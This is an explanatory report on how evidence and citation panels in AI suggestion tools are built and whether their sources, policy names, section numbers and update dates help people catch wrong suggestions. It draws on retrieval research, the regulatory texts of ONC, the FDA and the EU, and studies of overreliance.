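# Evidence and citation panels in AI suggestion interfaces: do sources, policy names and update dates help people check?

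## What an evidence panel is and how it is produced

An evidence panel is the part of an AI tool's screen that shows the sources offered in support of a suggestion. The suggestion can be an answer, a draft or a recommended action, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Designers add these panels because the language models that write the suggestions sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and a person is more likely to notice them with the source at hand.

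In an invented example, a benefits adviser has a client with £9,000 in savings who wants help from the council's hardship fund. The adviser types the question into an AI tool, which drafts a reply saying the client can apply because the savings limit is £10,000. Beside the draft, a panel shows a policy name (Hardship Fund Policy), a section number (4.2), a quoted passage ("An applicant may hold savings of up to £10,000") and an update date (3 March 2026). Other clients are waiting, and the adviser has to decide whether to send the draft.

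Real tools come close to this. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes an assistant that Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, has been developing with a government AI team. Caddy drafts replies from sources such as AdviserNet and the government website GOV.UK, and *Introducing Caddy*, its developers' account, adds that each answer comes with references. With Caddy, though, a supervisor checks the draft before the adviser sees it.

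### From document to panel

Most such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its guidance, is a good example of the steps because its developers have published so much about it.

The source pages are first indexed. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that Britain's technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, the team starts with more than 700,000 pages and removes document types likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends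 the new version to the index.

The chunks also need metadata (title, section, web address and dates). Without it there is no provenance, meaning no record of which document, version and passage a statement supposedly comes from. An interface cannot reliably show a section number, for example, unless it was stored at this stage. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), a decision note from the GOV.UK Chat project, explains why the team decided against moving to a Google search product. One reason was that chunks brought into that product could not carry metadata, so the chatbot would have lost its links to specific parts of a page.

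Splitting a document into chunks can also separate a passage from the text needed to understand it. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exception clause whose meaning depends on definitions much earlier in the document. Similarly, the adviser's policy might define "savings" in section 2 to include a partner's account, and a chunk that holds only section 4.2 would omit that definition.

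At the retrieval step, the system turns the question into an embedding too, finds the chunks whose numbers are nearest, and pastes them into the model's instructions. It can easily fetch a passage that looks right but comes from the wrong document. Reuter and colleagues found that, in a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of retrieved chunks came from a document other than the one holding the answer. This is close to a worst case, because such agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates. The error fell sharply when the researchers put a one-sentence summary of the parent document in front of every chunk. A council with a dozen schemes, each with a savings limit in much the same words, has a milder form of the problem.

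Document versions cause similar trouble. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when an office amends a policy from 30 days to 60 days, both versions look almost identical to the retriever. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested several systems with 100 questions about 34 pieces of software documentation that exist in many versions. Ordinary retrieval led to the right answer 58% of the time, while their own system, which records the order of versions and filters by it, reached 90%. The test is small and was run by the winning system's developers, so the size of the gap calls for some caution, but its direction is hardly surprising. To address the version problem, GOV.UK Chat gives more weight in its search results to more current and relevant types of document (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

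The model then receives the question, the chunks and an instruction to answer only from them, and writes its answer. Errors from the previous step carry through to this one. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on splitting up legal documents, traces invented legal advice to bad retrieval. Even with the right passages, the model can drop a condition, merge two rules, or fill a gap from its training data. According to the DSIT record, GOV.UK Chat asks its model to disregard that training, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, the system offers a partial one.

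Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that plain retrieval-augmented generation produces no citations. Developers have to add them, and there are two main ways to do so. The model can insert a source marker as it writes each sentence, or a separate pass can look for a passage to match each claim in the finished text. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) uses an elaborate kind of matching, which breaks both the answer and the source papers into single claims, pairs them up and flags any answer claim without a match. Other methods, which *C²-Cite* (2026) reviews, trace sources from signals inside the model.

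Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources during writing with matching them to the text afterwards, mostly using one small model of 8 billion parameters. On a set of factual claims, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations in the reference answers. Matching afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the citations. Larger models may well behave differently. With either method, a citation can point to a passage that shares words with the claim but doesn't support it. Auditors have measured how often this happens in several products.

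The interface then has to display all this, and a poor display can undo good work in the earlier steps. Truncating a passage may remove an important condition, such as a clause beginning with "unless". Linking to a whole document leaves the reader to search it, and whole documents are the most common unit of evidence in the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed (43%, against 12% for single sentences). *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence panel that cites individual pages, for reports that average about 65 pages.

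Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the chat's list of sources began as an aid for the developers and became a feature labelled "check this answer" after testers started following the links for reassurance. It also reports that some users thought the answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK. Those users could take a link to an official page as confirmation that the answer is right.

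### Showing sources and explaining the computation

The adviser's panel shows a document that is meant to support the draft, not the computation that produced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative sources, which back up an output, from contributive sources, which are training material that influenced the model to produce it. Citation methods provide corroborative sources but do little to explain the model's behaviour.

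Even when the system gives the model a source before it answers, the citation may not show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document saying so may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. The paper calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A citation matched to an answer afterwards is therefore always unfaithful, because the answer existed before the matching began.

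To test the citations a model adds while writing an answer, researchers copied a few words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the same question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, surface wording had attracted it. They estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. The citation moved in this way in 9% to 15% of cases on three collections of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 3% on a set drawn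 from the web. Khan and Bhuyan also object to the original scoring, which counted only answers where the planted words reappeared, because those words also appeared in 60% to 74% of answers when nothing was planted. The original 57% and these rates of 3% to 15% therefore don't measure quite the same thing. A moved citation doesn't show where the answer came from, but it does show that a well-formed citation is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

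Whether the model actually used the cited source doesn't matter very much to an adviser checking the draft on the screen. If section 4.2 really sets the limit at £10,000, it supports that figure either way. Faithfulness matters more to whoever maintains the tool. If the £10,000 came from training data, next year's drafts may still give that figure after the policy is amended, while citing the new policy. Faithfulness also affects how to read official wording. According to the DSIT record, users are given the pages that "have informed the answer". A log can confirm that the system gave those pages to the model, but a list of links cannot establish that a given sentence depended on them.

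A generated explanation, text in which a model justifies a suggestion, is no closer to the computation than a source passage is. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) on checking AI output, a model wrote the explanations in response to a separate prompt that told it to justify each answer, including answers the researchers had deliberately made false. A source passage at least consists of words that someone else had already written.

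### Three questions for the checker

Worledge and colleagues cite a simple test from earlier work for whether a passage supports a suggestion: put "According to this source" in front of the statement and see whether it still holds. The draft combined a statement that passes, "According to section 4.2, the savings limit is £10,000", with one that fails, "According to section 4.2, this client can apply". The second fails because the fund may also have rules on residence or income that the passage doesn't mention.

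A supported statement can still be wrong if the source is, so the adviser also needs to know whether the document is current and authoritative, such as the council's own policy rather than a summary on another website. The update date doesn't show whether a rule is in force. It records when someone last changed the document, perhaps to fix a typing error, and the rule may take effect on a different date. Suppose the council's March revision raised its limit from £6,000 to £10,000 with effect from 1 April. A client with £9,000 who applies on 20 March does not qualify because the limit is still £6,000, even though every item in the panel is accurate.

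Whether the rule applies depends on facts about the client that no policy document contains. If the client's partner has another £4,000 and the fund counts joint savings, the couple is over the limit. The magazine Tax Adviser describes a similar problem with a GOV.UK Chat answer. The answer may have been right in some circumstances, but it was based on pension income, while entitlement depended on total taxable income. The chatbot pointed to the relevant guidance further down, but the concern was that people would act on the opening statement and never reach the conditions.

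An adviser can use a quoted passage to check immediately whether the source supports the suggestion, provided the quotation is long enough. The policy name and date partly show whether the source is authoritative. The panel gives little help in judging whether the rule fits the client beyond the conditions it quotes, so the adviser has to ask the client.

### Measuring reliance

Irons and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the output. Reliance is easier to count. Suppose the adviser reviews 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

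| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions accepted, here 88%. Overreliance is the share of wrong suggestions accepted, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right suggestions rejected, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The share of correct decisions is 84%, because the adviser accepted 76 right suggestions and rejected 8 wrong ones.

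Accepting every suggestion unread would have scored 80%, only four points below that 84%. More than half of the wrong replies still went out. The overall score doesn't show this because most suggestions were right. It also gives a needless rejection the same weight as a wrong reply sent to a client, which few advisers would do.

The acceptance rate alone is a worse measure because it doesn't show whether people rejected right or wrong suggestions. Suppose a new panel lowers it from 88% to 80%, which is eight more rejections per 100 suggestions. If all eight are wrong suggestions, overreliance drops to 20% and correct decisions rise to 92%. If all eight are right, overreliance stays at 60%, under-reliance triples to 15% and correct decisions fall to 76%. Researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong to distinguish these cases, so many plant the errors themselves. Irons and colleagues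 made about 30% of their answers false.

Edited drafts fit the scheme less neatly because they are neither accepted nor rejected. Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead measured, letter by letter, how much the edited text differed from the model's version. None of these figures includes the time and effort needed to check whether a suggestion is right. At five minutes each, opening the full policy for all 100 drafts would take the adviser more than eight hours.

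## What the panel should contain, according to rules, standards and design work

A field in the panel is worth its space if it helps people spot an error in seconds, since opening the full policy takes minutes. Each field helps them spot only some errors. For example, a document name can show that the system fetched the wrong policy, but not that the council has since changed the right one.

### Identifying the source

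If the panel beside the hardship fund draft shows "Council Tax Support Scheme", the adviser can reject the draft without reading further. This only works if the panel gives each policy a distinct name. A file name such as "policy_final_v2.pdf" doesn't help, and neither does "Hardship Fund Policy" if the council runs two hardship funds.

The reader also has to know which documents the question covers. SpheriCity, a tool that Qayyum and colleagues built for searching city reports on waste and recycling, sometimes used a report on Athens in answers about a group of cities called Urban Ocean. An expert reviewer noticed because Athens isn't in that group. A newcomer might not have noticed, because the report was real and on the right subject. Even the right document name doesn't show that the document supports the draft. A familiar name can also reassure people too much, as GOV.UK's did with some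 testers of its chatbot.

A section number saves the reader a search and can expose some crude errors. If the policy has nine sections, a citation to section 14 must be wrong, though only someone who knows the policy or opens it will notice. A reader who checks only the cited section may also miss another that it depends on, as section 4.2 depends on the definition of savings in section 2. If the council renumbers its sections when it amends the policy, a section number without a version may lead to a different rule.

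Naming the issuing body helps people tell the council's own policy from a charity's summary of it, but is less help in telling apart documents from the same body. A council may publish a binding policy, a leaflet, a note for staff and a consultation draft on the same subject. Only the policy sets the savings limit, so the panel should also show the type of document.

A jurisdiction label helps people spot a rule that applies somewhere else. Scotland runs some benefits separately from England, so an English rule can be accurate and current but not apply to a client in Glasgow. SpheriCity made similar errors. It used Panama City, which is in Central America, in an answer about Southeast Asia, and it treated Florida as a city. A country label beside each passage would have made the first error obvious. But a label can't settle which jurisdiction covers a client who recently moved.

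### The passage and the link

The quoted passage lets people catch a wrong figure, a dropped condition or a claim the document never makes, but only if it comes with enough surrounding text. Suppose the sentence in section 4.2 continued "unless the applicant has received an award in the past 12 months, in which case the limit is £3,000". A panel that cut the quotation at "£10,000" would appear to confirm a draft that is wrong for some clients. Showing the whole numbered clause, with the matching words highlighted, is safer than showing a fixed number of characters.

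How a system splits documents limits what its panel can show. SpheriCity's similarity search uses chunks of 2,500 characters, each sharing 150 characters with its neighbour. That overlap, about 25 words, can keep a sentence whole when it crosses a boundary, but it can't include a definition from several pages earlier. Even a longer quotation, within reasonable limits, wouldn't solve this, so the panel also needs to link defined terms to their definitions or make the document easy to open.

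Software should copy the passage from the stored document. If the language model retypes it, the model may change a word or leave out a "not", so the reader would have to check the passage too.

A link to the exact place in the source lets the adviser read past the end of the quotation. The link normally opens the live page, while the quoted passage comes from a stored copy, so it can also reveal that the index is out of date, but only if the adviser clicks. The live page is a poor record of what the panel showed at the time. If a client complains in June about advice given in March, the council may have rewritten the page in between. If advisers may have to account for past advice, the tool also needs to keep the old copy.

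### Why one "last updated" label can mislead

A version number is useful only to someone who knows which version is current. "Version 3, replaced on 1 March" shows that a newer version exists, which "Version 3" alone does not. The newest version isn't always the right one, since a dispute about last year's award depends on last year's rules. A single date may not show whether a policy is current either, even though everyone knows today's date, because a policy page has several dates and one label can't include them all.

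Suppose that the adviser is still using the tool a year later, when the council decides to lower the savings limit again.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | The council last changes the policy page before the events below |
| 1 April 2026 | The £10,000 limit takes effect |
| 15 February 2027 | The tool copies the page into its index |
| 1 March 2027 | The council amends section 4.2, lowering the limit to £8,000 from 1 April |
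| 10 March 2027 | An editor corrects a typing error on the page |
| 17 March 2027 | The adviser asks about a client with £9,000 in savings |
| 1 April 2027 | The £8,000 limit takes effect |

On 17 March the tool drafts a reply from its February copy: the limit is £10,000 and the client can apply. On savings, this is correct for anyone who applies that day, but it leaves out the most useful advice, which is to apply before the end of the month.

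The date beside "last updated" depends on where the software gets it. If the software reads the live page, the label shows 10 March 2027. The policy then looks a week old, but that date belongs to a version the model was not given, and the update corrected a typing error. If the software uses the date stored with its copy, the label shows 3 March 2026. This is accurate, but the adviser may reject a correct figure because it looks a year out of date. Some tools might show the date of indexing, 15 February 2027, which is when the software copied the page, not when the council wrote the rule. None of the three dates shows that the limit will fall on 1 April.

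The same draft becomes wrong on 1 April if nobody has refreshed the index. If the label comes from the live page, the adviser sees an official policy, an exact quotation that supports the client and a date three weeks old. All three encourage the adviser to accept the draft, and the client's application fails.

Refreshing the index immediately, as GOV.UK Chat does, keeps the copy current but doesn't help when a page contains a rule that hasn't taken effect yet. Suppose the tool copies the page again on 11 March. The amended section 4.2 now gives only the £8,000 limit, and a note at the top of the page gives 1 April as the date the changes apply. If the system splits the page at its headings, the section and the note end up in separate chunks. On 17 March the model receives the section without the note and drafts a reply that turns the client away two weeks too early. The document, passage,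 version and update date are all correct, so the person checking the reply would need the effective date to spot the error.

A better panel would show each date separately. For the February copy, it could read: "In force from 1 April 2026. Copied from the council's website on 15 February 2027. Section 4.2 has changed since then." The software has to compare the stored section with the live one to produce the last line. If it compared only the page dates, it would also show a warning for the typing error, and people who see many unnecessary warnings may stop reading them.

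Someone has to record the effective date, which may appear only in a covering note or a committee decision. The date alone also doesn't show whether a new limit applies to applications made, decisions made or needs arising from 1 April. Staff need the transitional rule, if the council wrote one, to tell which limit applies to a client who applies on 30 March and gets a decision on 5 April.

### Missing and conflicting sources

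A blank panel could mean that the search found nothing or that the panel failed to load. If the panel instead shows a notice that the system found no source, the reader knows that the search came up empty and that the statement may come from the model's training. The notice has to apply to individual claims, because a notice for the whole draft won't appear when three sentences come from the policy and the fourth has no source.

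"No source found" means only that one search of one index returned nothing. The rule may be in a document that the index leaves out (GOV.UK Chat's index leaves out most of GOV.UK), or the system may have used the wrong search terms. An adviser would be mistaken to conclude from the notice that no rule exists.

Conflict notices are harder to build. Two documents with different savings limits may contradict each other, or one may be an old version or come from another council. The jurisdiction and effective date resolve many of these cases, which is another reason to store them. A notice can't settle which document takes precedence when two current ones conflict.

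One version of SpheriCity relies on the language model to flag conflicting evidence. It produces two draft answers using different search methods, then has the model merge them. Where the drafts differ, the model is supposed to note the discrepancy briefly and favour the more reliable evidence. Readers learn of the conflict only if the merged answer includes that note. Because the method compares drafts rather than documents, it can also overlook a conflict when both searches miss the same report.

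### What official texts require

Regulation of source information has gone furthest in medicine. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for medical records software. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had a certified system, according to survey data reported in The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to provide "source attributes" for decision support tools by the end of 2024.

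*HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists the attributes, which include a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, and the tool's use of data on demographics, health status and social circumstances. For predictive tools, developers had to add details such as the intended use and a description of the training data. They also had to make a plain-language description available to users, but could put it behind a link.

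Most of these attributes describe the tool as a whole. A doctor could find out who built a model for predicting infection and when they last revised it, but not which passage supported today's recommendation for a particular patient. The revision date has the same weakness as the council's, because the medical guideline behind the tool may have changed since the tool was revised.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. The rule removes all source attribute requirements, both for tools based on published evidence and for predictive tools. Developers may still offer the information. ONC kept a requirement for feedback on evidence-based tools, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

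ONC's proposal to withdraw the requirement cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In the final rule, as The National Law Review summarises it, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is weak evidence, because developers bore the cost of the requirement and had an interest in ending it. Low use would also be unsurprising when users had to follow a link to reach general information about a model. It doesn't follow that clinicians would ignore a quoted passage next to the recommendation. Still, a study showing better decisions would have strengthened the case for the requirement.

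Many of the objections concerned a different use of the information, which is evaluating AI products before buying them. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also argued that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI products themselves. A hospital can use a description of the training data when deciding whether to buy a tool, even if no doctor opens that description during an appointment. ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

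US medical device rules give developers another reason to show sources. Under a 2016 law, decision support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this criterion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

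The FDA recommends that developers identify the sources a recommendation is based on, such as "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version". For information about prescription drugs, it also says that software should display the source prominently, keep the information current and give users access to an up-to-date source. For instance, a tool that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted site such as DailyMed, which publishes drug labels. The link partly compensates for outdated information in the tool, but only if the doctor follows it.

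The agency also asks for information about the patient, which is missing from every field discussed so far. The output should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines to a patient's record. It identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. An equivalent panel for the adviser would reveal the joint savings problem by showing "Client's savings: £9,000. Partner's savings: not recorded" next to section 4.2.

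More fields also mean more to read, and the FDA warns against information overload. It recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available. It doesn't specify how many fields are too many, and experiments on layout are a better guide to that.

FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets this criterion, because a professional probably couldn't review the basis for its recommendations in time. FDA also considers how automated the software is. According to an article in The National Law Review, many healthcare settings could count as time-critical. The guidance doesn't cover benefits advice, but its reasoning applies to an adviser with a queue of clients, for whom a detailed panel may be of little use.

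FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible. FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask them to show that professionals who see the sources reject more wrong recommendations.

The EU's 2024 AI Act is broader and less specific. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions on matters such as their purpose, accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and override its output, and to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities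 use to assess eligibility for public assistance benefits, so an EU counterpart of the adviser's tool could fall under the law.

Neither article mentions passages, policy names or update dates. An evidence panel is one way to help meet the duties they set. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

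### Recording where a passage came from

A panel can show only the details the system has stored. *PROV-DM*, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common way to record provenance so that different programs can read it. The standard has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a passage. An activity is something that happens over a period, such as an indexing run. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

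In the savings example, the policy page as it stood on 15 February 2027 and the page as amended on 1 March are separate entities. The record marks the later page as a revision of the earlier one and names the council as the agent responsible for both. The indexing run is an activity that used the February page and generated the stored passage. Writing the draft is another activity, which used that passage. Software can trace the draft back through the passage to the February page, find that a revision exists and warn the adviser. A database that overwrites a single "last updated" field can't do this because it has lost the earlier state.

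The PROV standard has terms for the times when an entity was created and used, but no dedicated term for the date a rule takes legal effect, so a designer has to add one. Like other logs, a PROV record can show that the model received a passage but not that the answer depended on it. PROV also doesn't specify what appears on screen, so a complete record can sit in a log that helps an auditor but is never seen by the adviser about to send the reply.

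### Deriving fields from what users want

Designers can also ask users what they need from the panel. Qayyum and colleagues based SpheriCity's interface on informal interviews with three sustainability experts, who said they needed traceable evidence to justify recommendations to others. The team concluded that sources should be central to the interface, that answers should be structured bullet points rather than long prose, and that templates should help people phrase their questions. The resulting panel shows a report title and page number for each citation, and users can expand it to read the original text.

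The software records the page number when it extracts text from a report, and the number stays with the passage through splitting and retrieval. Qayyum and colleagues chose this method to keep the model from inventing citations, though they claim only that it reduces the risk. The precaution is sensible because a model that writes its own page numbers can cite a page that doesn't exist.

However, the system doesn't fully separate sources from text, at least in the version that merges two drafts. The published instructions for that version tell the model to cite reports by file name and page number, so it could copy a label wrongly or attach it to the wrong sentence. In a stricter design, the model would output only a code for each retrieved passage, and software would look up the title, page and dates and reject any code that didn't match. This would guarantee only that the page exists and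 that the system retrieved it. The sentence might still overstate what is on the page, as Qayyum and colleagues acknowledge about their own system.

To evaluate the tool, six experts rated answers to 13 questions, with three versions of each answer produced by different retrieval methods. They considered answers with specific reports and page numbers more credible, and were suspicious of untraceable claims. In an earlier workshop, three experts had also preferred partial answers that they could verify to complete ones that they couldn't. These findings suggest what specialists want, but they don't show that the panel improved anyone's decisions, because the study compared retrieval methods rather than answers with and without a panel. The researchers also didn't count the errors in the answers or how many of them the experts caught.

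One of the rating scale's three statements on accuracy was "I would trust the information in the chatbot's response without additional verification." Experts who agreed that they had less need to check therefore raised the accuracy score. This would be reasonable if the answers were right, but the experts' comments identified subtle errors and overgeneralisations in answers from the methods that scored higher for accuracy. A panel that made people confident enough to stop checking could do well on such a scale while overreliance rose.

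A field may be worth including even if it never changes a decision. The sustainability experts wanted page numbers partly to defend their recommendations, and a council handling a complaint needs to know which version of the policy its adviser saw. But researchers would need a comparison to find out whether a field helps people reject wrong suggestions. For the effective date, they could give two groups of advisers the same drafts, some of them wrong because the rule had not yet started or had already ended. One group would see only the update date, and the other would also see the effective date. If the effective date helps, the second group should accept fewer wrong drafts without rejecting more right ones.

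## Why people check some suggestions and accept others

An adviser may open the policy for one draft and send the next one unread because checking takes time and most drafts are right. According to the cost-benefit account, people check a suggestion when they expect the benefit to be worth the effort, and otherwise accept it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) applied this idea from behavioural economics to AI. They see overreliance as a choice about effort, whereas others had attributed it to bias or misplaced trust.

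### A simple model

The account can take the form of an illustrative model, in which a check is worth making when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from missing the error, and c is the time and effort a check takes.

Suppose the adviser believes that one draft in ten is wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to fix. The adviser can then expect a check to save an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes of correction. That is enough to justify reading a passage for 30 seconds, but not searching a manual for ten minutes.

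The panel may also change the adviser's estimate of p. If an official policy name and a neat quotation convince the adviser that only one draft in 100 is wrong, checking is worth only about 14 seconds of the adviser's time, so the adviser won't read even the passage that takes 30 seconds. A panel makes checking quicker but may also make it feel less necessary, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

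A quick check can also displace a thorough one, even when the adviser's beliefs are accurate. Suppose a missed error wastes 150 minutes. Without a panel, searching the manual takes ten minutes and prevents an average loss of 12, so the adviser searches and catches 80% of errors. With a panel, the adviser first reads a 30-second passage, which reveals only half of the errors because it leaves out definitions and exceptions. The adviser usually finds nothing wrong. The chance of an error is then about 5%, so a full search would prevent an average loss of only about six minutes, and the adviser skips it. The adviser saves time overall, but overreliance rises from 20% to 50%.

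*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this calculation in more detail. The worker also considers the time it takes to redo a faulty task and the chance of getting it wrong again, both of which make checking less valuable. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to verify the AI's output and the other to accept it unread.

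Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's losses from the employer's. The 30 minutes in the example is the adviser's own loss. If the client's wasted application and the council's time bring the total to five hours, a check is worth 24 minutes, so the ten-minute search is justified. An adviser who counts only the 30 minutes will skip it. They show mathematically that AI can make even a perfectly rational worker less valuable to an employer in this way, but not how often this happens.

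Each check also leaves people with less time and energy for others. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives each simulated reader a limited amount of effort, and every check uses some of it. The reader accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and the effort left. An adviser at the end of a long queue may therefore accept a draft they would have checked earlier in the day. But the simulation assumes this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that people act this way.

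### Evidence from mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online studies with 731 participants. In most of them, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error without solving the maze.

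The researchers expected the path to help most in the mazes that took the most effort to solve alone. As they predicted, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), and it made no clear difference in the smallest (10 by 10). They had also predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes but found no clear one. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough.

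Other studies directly varied the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, up, right") contain the same information as a highlighted path but take longer to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

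The final study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, although highlighted paths hadn't clearly reduced overreliance at either difficulty in the first study. The number of credits people give up for an explanation is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it stops them from accepting the AI's errors.

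These experiments are good tests of c and L, but they provide little evidence about p. The researchers deliberately minimised influences on trust, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was. A highlighted path also lacks the authority of the name of a council policy. Because the paths were perfect, tracing one always exposed a wrong suggestion, whereas a passage cited in a real panel may omit the clause that matters. The participants were crowdworkers solving puzzles, so their mistakes did not affect a client.

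### What makes an answer checkable

Evidence that is easy to check is of little use if it doesn't settle the question. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compiled 29 published results and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five of the 29, and all five showed this gain. Of the other 24, 21 showed no gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, which they made after the results were out.

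Two of their examples show why a quoted passage doesn't always let people check an answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted biography saying so, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the words "special effects wowed me", the reader can't, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible. Similarly, in the hardship fund draft, a quoted passage can confirm the savings limit, but section 4.2 alone can't settle whether the client can apply.

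Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Seeing a path to the AI's choice doesn't help much, since the other exits might be nearer. They expect people to benefit only from seeing the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, if a tool recommends the hardship fund as the best of three schemes, people can't confirm that from a passage in that fund's policy. The panel would need to include the terms of all three schemes.

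Fok and Weld's argument also affects how to read overreliance figures. They object to judging reliance by whether the suggestion turned out to be right, because a sensible decision can have an unlucky result. They would instead ask whether people accept the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose only one draft in 100 is wrong and a check takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 would take nearly 17 hours and save, on average, 24 minutes of corrections. An adviser who accepts them all has an overreliance of 100% but has made a reasonable choice, at least if the 30-minute loss per error includes the client's time. Overreliance is still worth measuring, since it shows how many errors get through, but a high figure doesn't prove that people were careless.

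### Finding the evidence and judging it

A panel can quote section 4.2, or it can display a model-written sentence such as "Section 4.2 confirms that this reply is correct." Both save time, but the quotation automates only the search and leaves the adviser to compare the passage with the draft, while the generated verdict automates the comparison too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate, such as gathering information or making the decision, and how far to automate them. They point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

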